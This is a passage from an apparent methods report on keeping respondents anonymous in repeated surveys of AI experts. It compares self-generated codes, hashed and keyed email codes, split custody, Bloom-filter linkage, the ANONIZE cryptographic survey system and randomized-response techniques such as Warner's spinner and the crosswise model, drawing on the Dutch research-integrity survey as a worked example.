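Some initials are much more common than others, so some codes are more likely than others. The four questions that Lipp and colleagues kept, three initials and a birth month, allow 210,912 combinations. But the team had to delete about 0.5% of records as duplicates within schools, which had about 70 participants each. A set of about 7,000 equally likely codes would produce that many duplicates. The effective number of codes is probably higher than 7,000, since some duplicates came from students who restarted the survey, but it can still be far smaller than the number of possible combinations.

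More questions reduce the number of shared codes but make each code easier to trace. The table shows both effects for 300 respondents from the invented field of 3,000 experts.

| Equally likely codes | Pairs of respondents with the same code | Respondents with a code of their own | People whose code is unique in the whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90 | 55% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 9 | 94% | 55% |
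| 50,000 | 0.9 | 99% | 94% |

If there are 500 possible codes, almost everyone shares a code with several colleagues, but the team can tell only about half of its respondents apart. Increasing the number to 50,000 lets the team tell nearly all of them apart, but anyone else who knows the facts behind the codes can do the same.

In *CANDIDATE*, a paper presenting a tool that generates short codes from names, Sandnes (2021) suggests using about ten times as many codes as participants. In a large city, thousands of residents share each code, which hides people well. A survey of 300 experts would use 3,000 codes. That is an average of only one person per code in this field, and 37% of the field would have a code that nobody else shares.

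Tolerating errors requires even more possible codes. Suppose the code consists of a birth month and two parents' initials, each equally likely to be any of 20 letters, which gives 4,800 combinations. Each code differs from 49 others in a single answer. In a wave of 300 people, about three strangers would match a given respondent exactly or with one error, so the team could not safely accept near matches. A seven-question code avoids this because most of its possible values are unused.

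School studies can keep their codes short because they match students only within the same school. *Effects of the ACT OUT! Social Issue Theater Program on Social-Emotional Competence*, a trial protocol, notes that self-generated codes work better within small units. An expert panel could match respondents within each employer, but it would then be unable to match people who changed jobs, whose answers it needs to distinguish changes in belief from changes in candor.

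### Looking up the answers

A code made from personal facts is easier to work out for a well-known AI researcher than for a Dublin teenager in 1989, whose mother's first name few strangers could find out. An encyclopedia entry may give the researcher's birth date, home town and school, and an interview or a family obituary may name the parents. Colleagues often know each other's birthdays. Anyone who has collected these facts can build the researcher's code and search the data file for it, and the survey team could do the same for everyone it invited.

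Studies differ in whether they call data collected with such codes anonymous. One Hong Kong study of teenagers, *Associations Between Parental Gaming Behaviors and Conversion From Internet Gaming Disorder Noncases*, does so although its codes combine birthdays, four digits of the parents' phone numbers and letters from the parents' names. *Understanding Psychological Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic Through ESM Data* uses a comparable code and calls the data pseudonymized, which is more accurate. According to Sandnes, data are not truly anonymous if a respondent could ask the team to find and delete her record. By this test, data linked to any code that she can rebuild are not anonymous.

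A team can at least keep the codes out of the file it publishes. *Reflections on the Development and Implementation of a University Student Health* describes an Australian student survey in which a data custodian replaced each student's code with a new one before the researchers saw any answers. This stops researchers and readers from working out a respondent's code and looking it up in the data, but the custodian still can. It also doesn't hide a respondent whose employer, tenure or sequence of estimates identifies her.

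Respondents also have to believe that the code protects them. Direnga and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated the difficulty of breaking their code at 4.85 on a scale from 0 to 5. However, *Developing and Validating a Novel Anonymous Method for Matching Longitudinal School-Based Data* warns that questions about birth months and initials can worry students and parents even when the code is technically anonymous. AI experts may well be harder to reassure, since many of them know how easily such facts can be combined to identify someone.

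### Codes that nobody can look up

A random code avoids the problem of public facts, because nobody could guess it from a respondent's biography. The survey website could show each respondent eight random characters in the first wave and ask her to keep them. With 32 possible characters in each position, there are more than a trillion codes, so shared codes and wrong links would almost disappear.

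The weakness is that people lose their codes. *Collecting quantitative experimental data from a non-WEIRD population* describes a study in Sierra Leone in which researchers gave villagers numbered cards to bring back for a second survey. Six months later, 28 of 291 people (10%) had lost theirs. The researchers had also written down names and codes in a notebook, which an anonymous panel could not do. Experts with password managers would probably lose fewer codes, but panels of experts also run for years. People who keep the code on a work laptop may lose it when they change employers, so the lost codes would again belong to those whose answers matter most. An employer who found the code on that laptop could also use it to find the employee's answers if the survey team ever released the codes.

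Another option is to build the code from facts that are not in any record. *Academic stress and employment anxiety among graduating students* asked students for their birth month and for two letters of a memorable word and a two-digit number, both of their own choosing. A colleague might know the month but would have to guess the rest. However, a fact obscure enough to be private is also easier to forget, as the German children's trouble with their first teacher's name shows. Adults may recall a childhood memory more reliably than the ten-year-olds recalled a teacher's name, but a spouse or an old friend may know the answer too.

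A panel could use private facts as a backup for people who lose a random code. It would have to collect them from everyone in the first wave, since it couldn't yet know who would need them. To test whether this works, the team could ask 100 expert volunteers the same private questions twice, six months apart, and count how many answers stayed the same. It could match each person's two sets of answers with temporary random codes sent by email. The volunteers would give up some privacy, so the test should not include questions about AI risk.

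## Linking waves through third parties and cryptography

Linking fails if respondents misremember a fact behind a code they made up themselves, or lose a random one. A survey team could instead compute the code from something it already has, such as the email address it sent the invitation to. It then has to stop people, ideally including its own staff, from recovering the address from the code.

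### Hashed email addresses

A hash function turns any text into a random-looking number of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same number, so a team that stores hashes instead of addresses can still match a person's answers across waves. With a good hash function, nobody can calculate the text from the number.

In a small field, an outsider can match hashed email addresses to names without reversing the hash. Someone with the addresses of all 3,000 people in a hypothetical field can hash them in well under a second and look for the results in the survey file. Each match links a name to a record. A deliberately slow hash function barely helps, because even at one second per address, hashing the whole list takes only 50 minutes.

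*No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) is a warning to companies from staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which takes action against deceptive privacy claims. The commission's former chief technologist Ed Felten showed in 2012 that guessing and checking could reverse the hash of a Social Security number in minutes, and the FTC staff write that it now takes seconds. There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, over 300,000 times the number of addresses in the invented field. The staff also describe a case against the online counseling service BetterHelp, which sent Facebook hashed email addresses of people seeking therapy. According to the commission's complaint, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would undo the hashing.

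Hashed addresses are also poor at linking responses across waves. Changing one character of an address gives a completely different hash, so a researcher who leaves a company and answers from her new university address looks like a new person.

### A key that somebody else holds

A keyed hash mixes a secret key $K$ into the calculation, so that the code is

$$c=H_K(\text{address}).$$

An outsider who has the list of addresses but not the key can't compute the codes, and a random 256-bit key is far too long to guess. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using Bloom filters* recommends HMAC, a standard keyed hash, for this reason.

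Anyone who has the key can still hash the whole list of addresses and match each code to a person. If the survey team holds the key, the survey is confidential at best, not anonymous, so a separate body, such as a university data service, should hold it instead. That body must also send the codes directly to respondents, for example in a personal survey link. If it returned a code for any address the team submitted, the team could submit all 3,000 addresses and do the same matching without the key.

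Every wave has to use the same key, because a new key would change every code. The key holder can destroy the key after the final wave. The linked answers remain usable, and nobody can compute the codes from names any more, as long as nobody kept a copy of the key or the codes.

### Names in one place, answers in another

Random codes can do the same job under split custody, where one body keeps the list of names and codes while the survey team keeps the codes and answers. *On the effectiveness of graph matching attacks against privacy-preserving record linkage* (Heng, Armknecht and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule behind this as the separation principle, under which each party sees only the data it needs for its own task.

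Split custody has practical advantages over a keyed hash. When a panelist changes employers, the custodian can enter her new address beside her old code, so her record stays linked. If she withdraws, the custodian can delete her entry. The team can also give the custodian the codes of those who have responded, so that the custodian can pay them and remind the others without anyone seeing names and answers together.

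The protection disappears if the two parties combine their files. Christen, Schnell and Vidanage (2025), in *Information Leakage in Data Linkage*, examine what the parties can learn through mistakes, curiosity or collusion. They point out that collusion need not be malicious. For example, an analyst might see a respondent's estimate jump from 2% to 90% and ask the custodian whether the link is right. If the custodian confirms it and adds that the respondent has just left OpenAI, the analyst may know who she is.

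According to Christen and colleagues, most government linkage projects assume that every party is fully trustworthy, while academic work on secure linkage usually assumes that the parties are curious but will follow the rules. The parties can even be two employees of the same organization, but that arrangement would be weak protection for a survey of AI company staff, since one manager could ask for both files.

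Split custody does help against theft. Suppose each file has a 2% chance of being stolen in any year. Over ten years, the chance that a particular file is stolen is about 18%, but the chance that both are stolen is about 3%. The 3% figure holds only if the risks are independent, which they are not if both parties use the same cloud provider.

Using a custodian helps less against a court, which can order both the custodian and the researchers to hand over their files. Putting the custodian in another country may slow this down but does not rule it out. The surest defense is to destroy the list of names as soon as the panel ends.

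European law may treat the team's half of the data more leniently. According to the National Law Review, an EU court has held that coded data can count as anonymous for a recipient who has no means of identifying the people in it. The EDPB's draft guidelines are similar on this point. But a team that knows the field and has each respondent's employer, tenure and role would find it hard to claim that it has no means of identifying them.

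### Bloom filters and misspelled names

Medical researchers often have to link records from organizations that never shared a code. A hospital may have a patient as Katherine and a death registry may have her as Katharine, and the hashes of those two names have nothing in common. Bloom filters solve this problem. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at zero. As *Evaluation of approximate comparison methods on Bloom filters for probabilistic linkage* explains, software splits the name into pairs of letters and hashes each pair to choose which bits to set to one. Names with many pairs in common therefore have many ones in common. Each spelling of Katherine has eight pairs, and they share six, which gives a similarity of

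$$\frac{2\times6}{8+8}=0.75.$$

The method links records well. *A blinded evaluation of privacy preserving record linkage with Bloom filters* (Randall, Wichmann and colleagues, 2022) compared two teams linking the same Australian hospital and death records, one without seeing any names and the other from the plain text. For 99.3% of 68,955 deaths, both teams found the same hospital records. The plain-text team found additional correct links for 383 deaths and the blinded team for 42. Many of the blinded team's misses came from a mistake in setting up the comparison rather than from the encoding.

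However, the resemblance between names that makes this possible also helps attackers. Someone with a list of unencoded names and addresses can build a network linking people whose details are similar, do the same for the encoded records, and look for people in the same position in both networks. Heng and colleagues tested this graph matching attack on 4,000 simulated people. The 1,000 matches ranked as most confident were all correct when the two lists covered the same people, but none were correct when the lists were random samples with less than 90% overlap.

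The researchers measured overlap as twice the number of people on both lists, divided by the combined length of the lists. If 1,000 of 3,000 invited experts respond, the team encodes only those respondents, and an attacker has the invitation list, the overlap is $2\times1{,}000/4{,}000=50\%$, so this attack would probably fail. If the team encoded its whole invitation list, the overlap would be 100%. Adding fake records equal in number to a quarter of the list reduced the attack's success from 100% to zero.

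More recent work is less reassuring. In *Breaking BAD?*, Armknecht and Schäfer (2026) write that researchers should no longer consider the standard encodings secure, because graph matching works against them. They also broke a Bloom filter variant that scrambles the bits further and had resisted every previous attack, re-identifying up to 91.6% of records. Their proposed replacement resists every attack they tried, but it could also fail against a new one. Systems already in use may be weaker still. *Developing realistic attack models for privacy preserving record linkage*, a summary of a project funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), reports that the method German cancer registries use is more vulnerable to "almost trivial attacks" than earlier publications had suggested.

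Randall and colleagues advise giving encoded records only to a trusted third party under contract, so the encoding supplements split custody rather than replacing it. A panel that can write to its members has little need for Bloom filters, because it can give each member a code. Bloom filters would be useful mainly for linking surveys by separate teams that had each collected names.

### ANONIZE: proving eligibility without giving a name

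Under every scheme so far, one party, or two together, could link a name to an answer. *ANONIZE* (Hohenberger, Myers and colleagues, 2014) describes a survey system that prevents this. It has a registration authority, which checks identities, and a survey authority, which in an expert panel would be the survey team. Even if both are dishonest and share everything they know, they can't tell who gave which answer.

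Each respondent registers once. Her computer picks a large random number $x$, which never leaves the computer. It sends the registration authority her name, a commitment that fixes $x$ without revealing it, and a proof that she knows $x$. The authority checks her identity, makes sure that she hasn't registered before, and signs her name and the commitment together. Her computer stores the signature as her credential.

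To open a survey, the team publishes a list of eligible people and signs each name together with the survey's number, $v$. The team doesn't need to contact the registration authority or the respondents to do this.

The respondent's computer sends her answer with a one-time token and a proof, but not her name. The proof shows that she holds a credential from the registration authority, that the name in it is on the team's list, and that the token was computed from her secret number and this survey's number. It does not reveal which name on the list is hers. It also covers the text of her answer, so nobody can attach it to a different answer.

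A proof of this kind is called zero-knowledge because it shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The idea is easiest to see in a simplified version of the proof at registration. Suppose that the respondent has published $y=g^x$, in a number system where nobody can feasibly calculate $x$ from $y$. To prove that she knows $x$, she picks another random number $b$ and sends $a=g^b$. The authority replies with a random challenge $c$. She returns $z=b+cx$, and the authority checks that

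$$g^z=a\,y^c.$$

The equation holds because $g^{b+cx}=g^b(g^x)^c$. The authority learns nothing about $x$ from $z$, since the unknown $b$ masks it. A cheat could prepare an $a$ and a $z$ that fit one challenge, but only by guessing that challenge in advance. Anyone who could answer two different challenges $c$ and $c'$ for the same $a$, with answers $z$ and $z'$, could calculate $x=(z-z')/(c-c')$, and so must already know $x$. ANONIZE replaces the authority's challenge with a hash of the first message, so the respondent can send the whole proof at once.

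The token prevents double answers. It is

$$F_x(v)=E^{1/(x+v)},$$

where $E$ is a public constant. The same person in the same survey always gets the same token, so the team can spot a second answer and use it to replace the first. To anyone who doesn't know $x$, the token looks like a random number.

ANONIZE hides a respondent only among the people on a survey's list. A team could expose someone by setting up a survey for her alone, or learn where every respondent works by setting up a separate survey for each employer. ANONIZE therefore lets respondents check who else is on the list before they answer.

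### One pseudonym for the whole study

If a team ran each wave of a panel as a new ANONIZE survey, it could not link a respondent's answers across waves, and the panel would become a series of cross-sections. Each wave would have its own number, so a respondent's tokens $F_x(v_1)$ and $F_x(v_2)$ would look unrelated. Hohenberger and colleagues designed ANONIZE this way so that even an attacker who knows which answers a respondent gave in other surveys can't recognize her in a new one.

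To link waves on purpose, the team can compute the token from the name of the study instead of the number of the wave:

$$P=F_x(\text{study name}).$$

$P$ is the respondent's pseudonym for that study. It is the same in every wave, and the team can reject a second answer under the same pseudonym within a wave. A study with a different name would produce a different pseudonym for the same respondent, so two teams could not combine their files unless they had agreed on one study name. Respondents could see that name before answering.

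ANONIZE would need almost no change to link waves. A team could run the whole panel as a single survey and add the wave number to each answer. When a second answer arrived with the same token, the team would keep both instead of deleting the first. The list of eligible people can grow while a survey is open, so newcomers to the field could join in later waves. No published expert panel seems to have tried this approach.

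As with any lasting code, someone who recognizes a respondent in one wave can then read her answers from all of them.

The table compares the schemes. It assumes that the thief has a list of everyone in the field, and that the answers, their timing and network addresses don't help identify respondents.

| Scheme | Could a thief with the answer file name respondents? | Could the survey team? | Could the team and the second body together? |
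|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed addresses | Yes | Yes | – |
| Keyed hash, team holds the key | No | Yes | – |
| Keyed hash, separate key holder | No | No | Yes |
| Split custody with random codes | No | No | Yes |
| ANONIZE with one pseudonym per study | No | No | No |

With ANONIZE (last row), nobody knows who has answered, so the team has to send reminders to everyone and can't easily pay people for responding. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could not use it without redesigning its payments and prizes. Split custody is probably the better compromise for most panels, but ANONIZE makes more sense when respondents mainly fear the survey team itself or a court order.

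### Speed and use

Computing time is not an obstacle. Hohenberger and colleagues tested ANONIZE on one processor core of a 2009 iMac. Preparing a list of 300 people took 0.7 seconds. Each answer took about 0.09 seconds to submit and 0.12 seconds to check, so checking 3,000 answers would take about six minutes. Checking them would take just under two hours if the cryptography used larger numbers, for which the security proof rests on more standard assumptions.

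In *CAnonize*, Lonfils, Pereira and colleagues (2026) present a faster system with the same privacy guarantees as ANONIZE. On a modern laptop, submitting an answer took 37 milliseconds and checking it took 97, compared with 157 and 250 for their own version of ANONIZE. The conference that published the paper lists the software as available and the results as reproduced.

According to Lonfils and colleagues, universities have used ANONIZE for class surveys, and the Brave web browser used it in a program that compensates online content creators. Brave later replaced it, partly because of the computing it required and partly because the company needed features better suited to collecting usage data. Computing time matters much less for a panel of 300 people than for a browser with millions of users.

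### Lost and stolen secrets

A respondent who loses her secret number can't answer under her old pseudonym. The registration authority could let her register again, but her new secret would give her a new pseudonym, so she would look like a newcomer. Allowing this would also let someone answer twice by falsely claiming to have lost a secret.

If panelists lost their secrets between waves as often as the villagers in Sierra Leone lost their cards (10%), only 66% would have an unbroken record after five waves, even if everyone kept answering. Under split custody, the custodian would resend a lost code.

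Respondents can back up the secret, but anyone who finds a copy can compute the pseudonym and look up the respondent's answers if the team has published them. An employer could also press an employee to hand over her secret and show which record is hers. ANONIZE has no defense against this, because a respondent can always identify her own answer, which also lets her check that the team counted it.

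### Times and network addresses

A survey website normally receives each visitor's network address, which the cryptography does not hide, and an address that belongs to a small company's office may reveal the employer. Hohenberger and colleagues therefore assume that respondents connect through a proxy, which forwards the message from its own address, or through Tor, which passes it through several relays. Lonfils and colleagues make the same assumption. But an employee who uses Tor on a work laptop might attract the attention she wants to avoid.

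Timing can also identify people. The University of Virginia's course evaluation system showed who had already responded, which could reveal the order in which students had taken part. Anyone who also saw the comments in order of arrival could match them to names. An expert survey that receives 300 answers in two weeks gets fewer than one an hour on average. If a panelist tells a colleague at lunch that she has just filled in the survey, a file with exact times may leave only one or two responses that could be hers.

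Registration creates a similar problem in the first wave. If someone registers and an anonymous answer arrives 20 minutes later, the answer is probably theirs. The team can avoid this by registering everyone well before the survey opens. It can also delete arrival times and shuffle the records, as Bensinger did, but respondents have to trust the team to do so, which the system was meant to make unnecessary.

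### Whether respondents believe it

Protection improves candor only if respondents believe in it. Few people can check a cryptographic proof, and even an AI researcher who reads the published code can't easily confirm that the survey website is running it. A dishonest team could send one respondent an altered page that copies her secret. An independent organization could supply the software and let outsiders inspect it, but respondents would then have to trust that organization.

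No one seems to have tested whether people report different estimates of AI risk when cryptography, rather than a promise, protects their anonymity. The students in Ong and Weiss's study admitted more when they were anonymous, but they only had to leave their names off a questionnaire. A respondent who has to register with an authority, install software and store a secret may feel less anonymous, even though her protection is much stronger.

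The extra steps may also put people off. If a third of a panel of 300 gave up at registration, the minimum detectable change would rise from 2.9 points to 3.5 under the earlier assumptions. This loss of precision is modest, but the people who gave up might differ from those who stayed.

### Answers that identify their author

Cryptography can remove the link between a name and a record, but it can't change what the record contains. If an outsider can recognize a respondent from her background facts, comments or sequence of estimates, they can do so just as easily when the survey uses ANONIZE as when it keeps a list of names.

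The survey team could recognize her in the same way, because it sees the full answers before it removes anything. ANONIZE would protect respondents from the team only if the questionnaire also left out most background facts. If the team asked only whether someone worked at a company, a university or a nonprofit, most respondents would share their answer with hundreds of others, but the team could no longer tell when someone had moved from one company to another.

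## Randomized response in the Dutch survey of research misconduct

Cryptography can hide who sent an answer, but the survey team still reads it. Randomized response protects the answer itself by letting chance partly determine what each person reports. A single answer is therefore weak evidence about the person who gave it, but the team knows the odds and can estimate how common the behavior is in the whole group. In 2020, the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity used this method to ask thousands of scientists whether they had committed research fraud.

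### Asking 6,813 researchers about fraud

The survey was open to everyone from doctoral candidates to full professors who did at least eight hours of research a week at the country's 15 universities and seven university medical centers. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports that 9,529 eligible people started the survey and 6,813 finished. Respondents couldn't skip questions, so anyone who didn't want to answer one had to quit.

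The team used randomized response for only two questions, on whether respondents had fabricated data or results in the past three years, or falsified them by manipulating materials, data or results. It argued, based on a meta-analysis of 35 years of research, that the method helps most when a question is very sensitive. But the method also takes longer, so the team asked directly about 11 lesser faults, such as leaving a study's flaws out of a paper.

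The paper does not describe the survey's chance device, but it cites a method the statistician Kuk proposed in 1990. In Kuk's method, a respondent privately draws one card from each of two decks. Suppose 80% of the cards in the first deck and 20% of those in the second are red. Someone who has fabricated data names the color of the card from the first deck, and everyone else names the color of the card from the second. If 4% of researchers have fabricated data, only 14% of those who say "red" have fabricated data. The Dutch questions accepted only yes or no, so the survey may have used a variation of Kuk's method.

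An outside firm, Kantar Public, sent the invitations and reminders, and the researchers never handled respondents' email addresses. Kantar did not store network addresses, and it gave the researchers the answers only after they had publicly registered their analysis plan. The few background facts in the analysis (field, rank, gender, type of research and whether the employer supported the survey) allow 144 combinations, with an average of about 47 respondents each, compared with fewer than two in the invented field of 3,000 experts.

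According to The Embassy of Good Science, a website on research ethics, Kantar deleted each person's email address once they had answered or refused. This protected respondents but made a panel impossible, because nobody could link a person's answers in a second wave to their answers in the first.

### How much the chance device cost

The table gives the estimated percentage of researchers who had committed each kind of fraud, with 95% confidence intervals.

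| Field | Fabrication | Falsification | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and medical sciences | 5.5 (3.2–7.7) | 4.9 (2.7–7.2) | 10.4 (7.1–13.7) |
| Social and behavioral sciences | 4.8 (2.2–7.5) | 2.0 (0–4.6) | 5.7 (1.8–9.5) |
| Natural and engineering sciences | 2.5 (0–5.5) | 5.3 (2.2–8.4) | 7.6 (3.1–12.1) |
| Arts and humanities | 0.7 (0–5.1) | 6.1 (1.4–10.9) | 8.4 (1.6–15.3) |
| All respondents | 4.3 (2.9–5.7) | 4.2 (2.8–5.6) | 8.3 (6.2–10.3) |

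If the team had asked directly and found the same 4.3%, the margin of error would have been about 0.5 points instead of 1.4. The 6,813 randomized answers were therefore about as informative as 800 direct ones. The added noise affected the smaller groups most. In the arts and humanities, the estimated share who committed at least one of the two kinds of fraud is larger than the sum of the separate estimates for each kind, which is impossible for real shares and must come from noise.

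Earlier surveys mostly found that 2–3% of researchers admitted to misconduct. Gopalakrishna and colleagues think that their higher figures may be more valid because of randomized response. That is plausible, but careless answers could have the same effect. With a symmetrical device like the two decks above, people who ignore the instructions and answer at random look, on average, like a group in which half have committed fraud. If the true rate of fabrication were 2% and 5% of respondents answered at random, the estimate would be

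$$0.95\times2\%+0.05\times50\%=4.4\%.$$

The team also cites a randomized-response survey of 140 people, which found that 4.5% had falsified research. If its noise was similar to the Dutch survey's, its standard error was about 5 percentage points, so its similar result is weak support for the Dutch estimate.

### The universities that declined

Five universities and three medical centers supported the survey by giving Kantar their researchers' addresses and encouraging them to respond. For the other 14 institutions, the team had to collect addresses from websites and publication databases. While the survey was open, Gopalakrishna told UKrant, a Groningen university newspaper, that only 8 to 9% were responding and that many people didn't even open the email (*UG refuses to cooperate on national 'sloppy science' survey*). The final response rate was 21% at the supporting institutions, but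 the team could not calculate a reliable rate for the others.

The universities gave various reasons for not participating. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Frustrated ambitions* reports that Utrecht's president, Henk Kummeling, told *Science* he thought the survey was biased because it asked about bad practices. The team added questions on data sharing and open science, but this did not persuade the universities. Utrecht and Eindhoven also said that a planned evaluation of the national code of conduct would be more useful. Erasmus University had already surveyed its own staff and objected that the national survey would provide "no data per university", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Largest research into scientific integrity ever, but many universities do not participate*.

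Partly to protect respondents' privacy, the survey produced no results for individual universities, which gave the universities less reason to help. An AI company might raise the same objection to a survey that publishes results only for the whole industry.

Gopalakrishna suspected that universities feared what the survey would find. Serge Horbach, who had studied how universities handle reports of fraud, thought they had several legitimate reasons to decline, but that concern for their image seemed the most prominent. Others disliked the questionnaire. Klaas van Veen, a vice dean at Groningen, gave up in under ten minutes. In UKrant's *Searching for sloppy science*, he compared the survey's questions to asking travelers to the United States whether they have ever committed a terrorist act, and said nobody in their right mind would say yes. Randomized response is meant to solve this problem,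 but he may have quit before reaching the two questions that used it.

The survey probably lost many respondents because of the refusals, but the effect on its estimates is unclear. The odds of admitting fraud were 1.09 times as high at supporting institutions as at the others, but the confidence interval, from 0.64 to 1.85, is too wide to rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

### Warner's spinner

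Warner introduced the method in *Randomized Response* (1965), which proposed giving each respondent a spinner that the interviewer could not see. In a survey about AI risk, the spinner would choose between two statements, "I put the risk above 10%" and "I do not put the risk above 10%". The respondent would say only whether the chosen statement was true of her.

Suppose the spinner chooses the first statement with probability $p$, and a share $\pi$ of experts put the risk above 10%. An expert says yes if she is above 10% and got the first statement, or if she is not and got the second. The expected share of yes answers is therefore

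$$\lambda=\pi p+(1-\pi)(1-p).$$

Solving for $\pi$ and using the observed share of yes answers, $\hat\lambda$, gives Warner's estimator:

$$\hat\pi=\frac{\hat\lambda+p-1}{2p-1}.$$

With $p=0.75$ and a true share of 30%, about 40% of respondents say yes. The team recovers the 30% by calculating $(0.40-0.25)/0.5$. For someone who knows a colleague's answer, a yes raises the chance that the colleague is above 10% from 30% to only 56%, and a no lowers it to 12.5%.

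The variance of the estimate has one part due to sampling and another due to the spinner:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi)=\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{n}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n(2p-1)^2}.$$

With 300 people, a true share of 30% and $p=0.75$, the spinner method gives a standard error of 5.7 points. A direct question would give 2.6 points if everyone told the truth, and matching that with the spinner would take about 1,370 people.

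The next table shows the same calculation for other spinners. The last column shows how large the bias in direct answers must be for the spinner to give a more accurate estimate, assuming the spinner removes all of that bias. The more accurate estimate is the one with the smaller sum of variance and squared bias.

| $p$ | Chance that someone who says yes is above 10% | Standard error, 300 people | People needed to match 300 direct answers | Break-even bias, 300 people |
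|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 39% | 14.4 points | 8,900 | 14 points |
| 0.75 | 56% | 5.7 points | 1,370 | 5 points |
| 0.9 | 79% | 3.4 points | 500 | 2 points |

At $p=0.5$, the answers would carry no information at all.

The break-even bias is approximately the standard deviation of the spinner's noise,

$$\frac{1}{2p-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p=0.75$, the spinner gives a more accurate estimate only if direct questioning would understate the share by more than 5 points with 300 people, or about 12 points with 49, the number in the 2019 panel. If the true answer of 30% of experts is above 10%, one in six of them would have to hide it to reach that threshold with 300 people, and about two in five with 49. A larger share of the cheaters in Ong and Weiss's confidential survey hid their cheating, but nobody has measured concealment among AI experts.

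Warner knew that the spinner could make estimates either more or less accurate. In one of his examples, 60% of 1,000 people belong to a majority group, and a tenth of the minority falsely claim to belong to it when asked directly. The spinner's mean squared error is about a fifth of the direct question's with $p=0.9$, but 3.4 times as large with $p=0.6$. These comparisons assume that everyone using the spinner follows the instructions.

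The method also adds much more noise than the team would need to add after collecting honest answers. At $p=0.75$, either answer is at most three times as likely under one truth as under the other, which corresponds to $\varepsilon\approx1.1$ in differential privacy. With 300 people, the spinner adds noise of 5 percentage points to the published share. If respondents trusted the team with their honest answers, it could give the share the same protection with only 0.4 points of noise, about a twelfth as much.

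### Adding noise to a probability

A yes-or-no question about whether someone puts AI risk above 10% would miss a change in their estimate from 15% to 60%. Warner suggested dividing a scale into classes and asking a separate randomized question about each. A team could do this with five ranges of probability for AI risk, but a person's five answers together would reveal more than any one alone. Two people in different ranges have different true answers to two of the five questions, so the full set of answers could favor one of those ranges over the other by 9 to 1.

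Respondents can also add a random number to their estimate. Suppose an expert draws one of seven cards marked −30, −20, −10, 0, 10, 20 and 30, adds it to her estimate and reports only the sum. The cards average zero, so the mean of the reports is still an unbiased estimate of the mean belief. If beliefs have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the cards have standard deviation $\tau$, the standard error is

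$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{n}}.$$

These cards have a standard deviation of exactly 20 points. If people's beliefs have the same standard deviation, the cards raise the standard error for 300 people from 1.2 points to 1.6, and the survey needs twice as many people for the same precision.

That is much more efficient than the spinner, but the protection is uneven. Someone who believes 2% and draws −30 reports −28, which reveals their answer because no other possible probability and card add up to −28. The cards also leave the last digit unchanged, so a report of 23 cannot come from someone who believes 20%. Finer steps would solve the second problem, but any noise with a maximum size would still leave people at the ends of the scale exposed.

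Noise without a maximum, such as Laplace noise, can give everyone the same guarantee as the spinner, but the Laplace noise added to each report would need a standard deviation of about 129 points. The average of 300 such reports would have a standard error of 7.5 points.

Some methods are also too demanding for respondents. *New randomized response technique for estimating the population total* (2021) criticizes older approaches to numerical answers because they require respondents to do "non-trivial arithmetic operations" and statisticians to design suitable decks of cards. A website could do the arithmetic, but respondents would have to enter their original estimates and would again have to trust the team.

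### What happens in the second wave

Randomized response loses most of its value for measuring change if respondents spin again in each wave. At $p=0.75$, the spinner's noise alone gives the difference between two waves of 300 people a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.75}{300}}\approx7.1\text{ points}.$$

Multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable change of about 20 points in the share of experts above 10%.

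Linking each person's answers across waves adds little precision when the answers are randomized. If 30% of respondents are above 10% in each wave and their positions correlate at 0.6 between waves, linkage lowers the minimum detectable change from 10.5 points to 6.6 with direct answers, but only from 22 to 21 with randomized ones. A panel that used the spinner would therefore take on the privacy risk of linkage for almost no gain in precision.

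Repeated answers also weaken the protection. Each newly randomized answer can favor one truth over the other by 3 to 1, so five identical answers favor it by $3^5=243$ to 1. An expert who stays above 10% throughout has about a 24% chance of giving five yes answers in a row. Over 12 waves she would give nine yes answers and three no answers on average, and that record would favor the truth by 729 to 1. Drawing a new card for each numerical estimate has the same weakness. Averaging 16 reports from a person whose belief stays the same reduces the noise from 20 points to 5.

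The alternative is to keep the first random draw. If an expert judges the same statement in every wave and never changes her mind, her answer stays the same and never favors either possible truth by more than 3 to 1. But if she moves across the 10% line, her answer flips, so a reader learns for certain that she changed her mind. The reader doesn't learn the direction unless other information reveals it. If four in five of the people who crossed the line moved up, a flip from no to yes would mean a 92% chance that she moved up.

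Keeping each expert's draw the same across waves still obscures change in the group. Experts whose views move in the same direction can switch their answers in opposite directions, so much of the movement cancels out. The minimum detectable change is about 13 points, which is smaller than with fresh draws but still twice that with direct questions. A colleague who learns an expert's real view at the time of any one wave can also work out which statement the expert is judging, and then interpret her answers in all the other waves.

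For numerical estimates, however, keeping the same card lets the panel measure average change as precisely as direct answers would. If an expert adds 20 to her estimate both times, the 20 cancels out, just as a constant candor bias would. For 300 people, the minimum detectable change is 2.9 points with the same cards and would be 5.4 with fresh ones. The drawback of keeping the same card is that each person's exact changes are visible, and an unusual sequence of changes can identify her.

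### Birthdays and lists

The crosswise model replaces the spinner with a fact about the respondent. An expert could see the statements "I put the risk above 10%" and "My mother was born in January, February or March". She reports only whether her answers to the two statements are the same (both true or both false) or different. If a quarter of mothers were born in those months, the mathematics is the same as for a spinner with $p=0.25$, which adds the same noise as one with $p=0.75$.

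*Pouring water into wine* (Walzenbach and Hinz, 2019) explains that the crosswise model needs no random device and gives respondents no obviously safe answer to protect themselves with. But a birthday, used in place of the device, is a poor source of randomness in a small expert field, because a colleague who knows it can decode the answer. The birthday also stays the same in every wave of a panel, so it has the same advantages and risks as a random draw that is made once and kept.

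*The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) notes that researchers consider the model more prone to random answers than other versions of randomized response. If 20% of experts answered at random, a true share of 5% would look like 14%, and a true share of 30% like 34%. A real rise from 30% to 40% would appear as a rise of 8 points. The original model cannot detect such errors because it has only one observed proportion to estimate one unknown. The extended version has enough information to test whether the answers fit the model.

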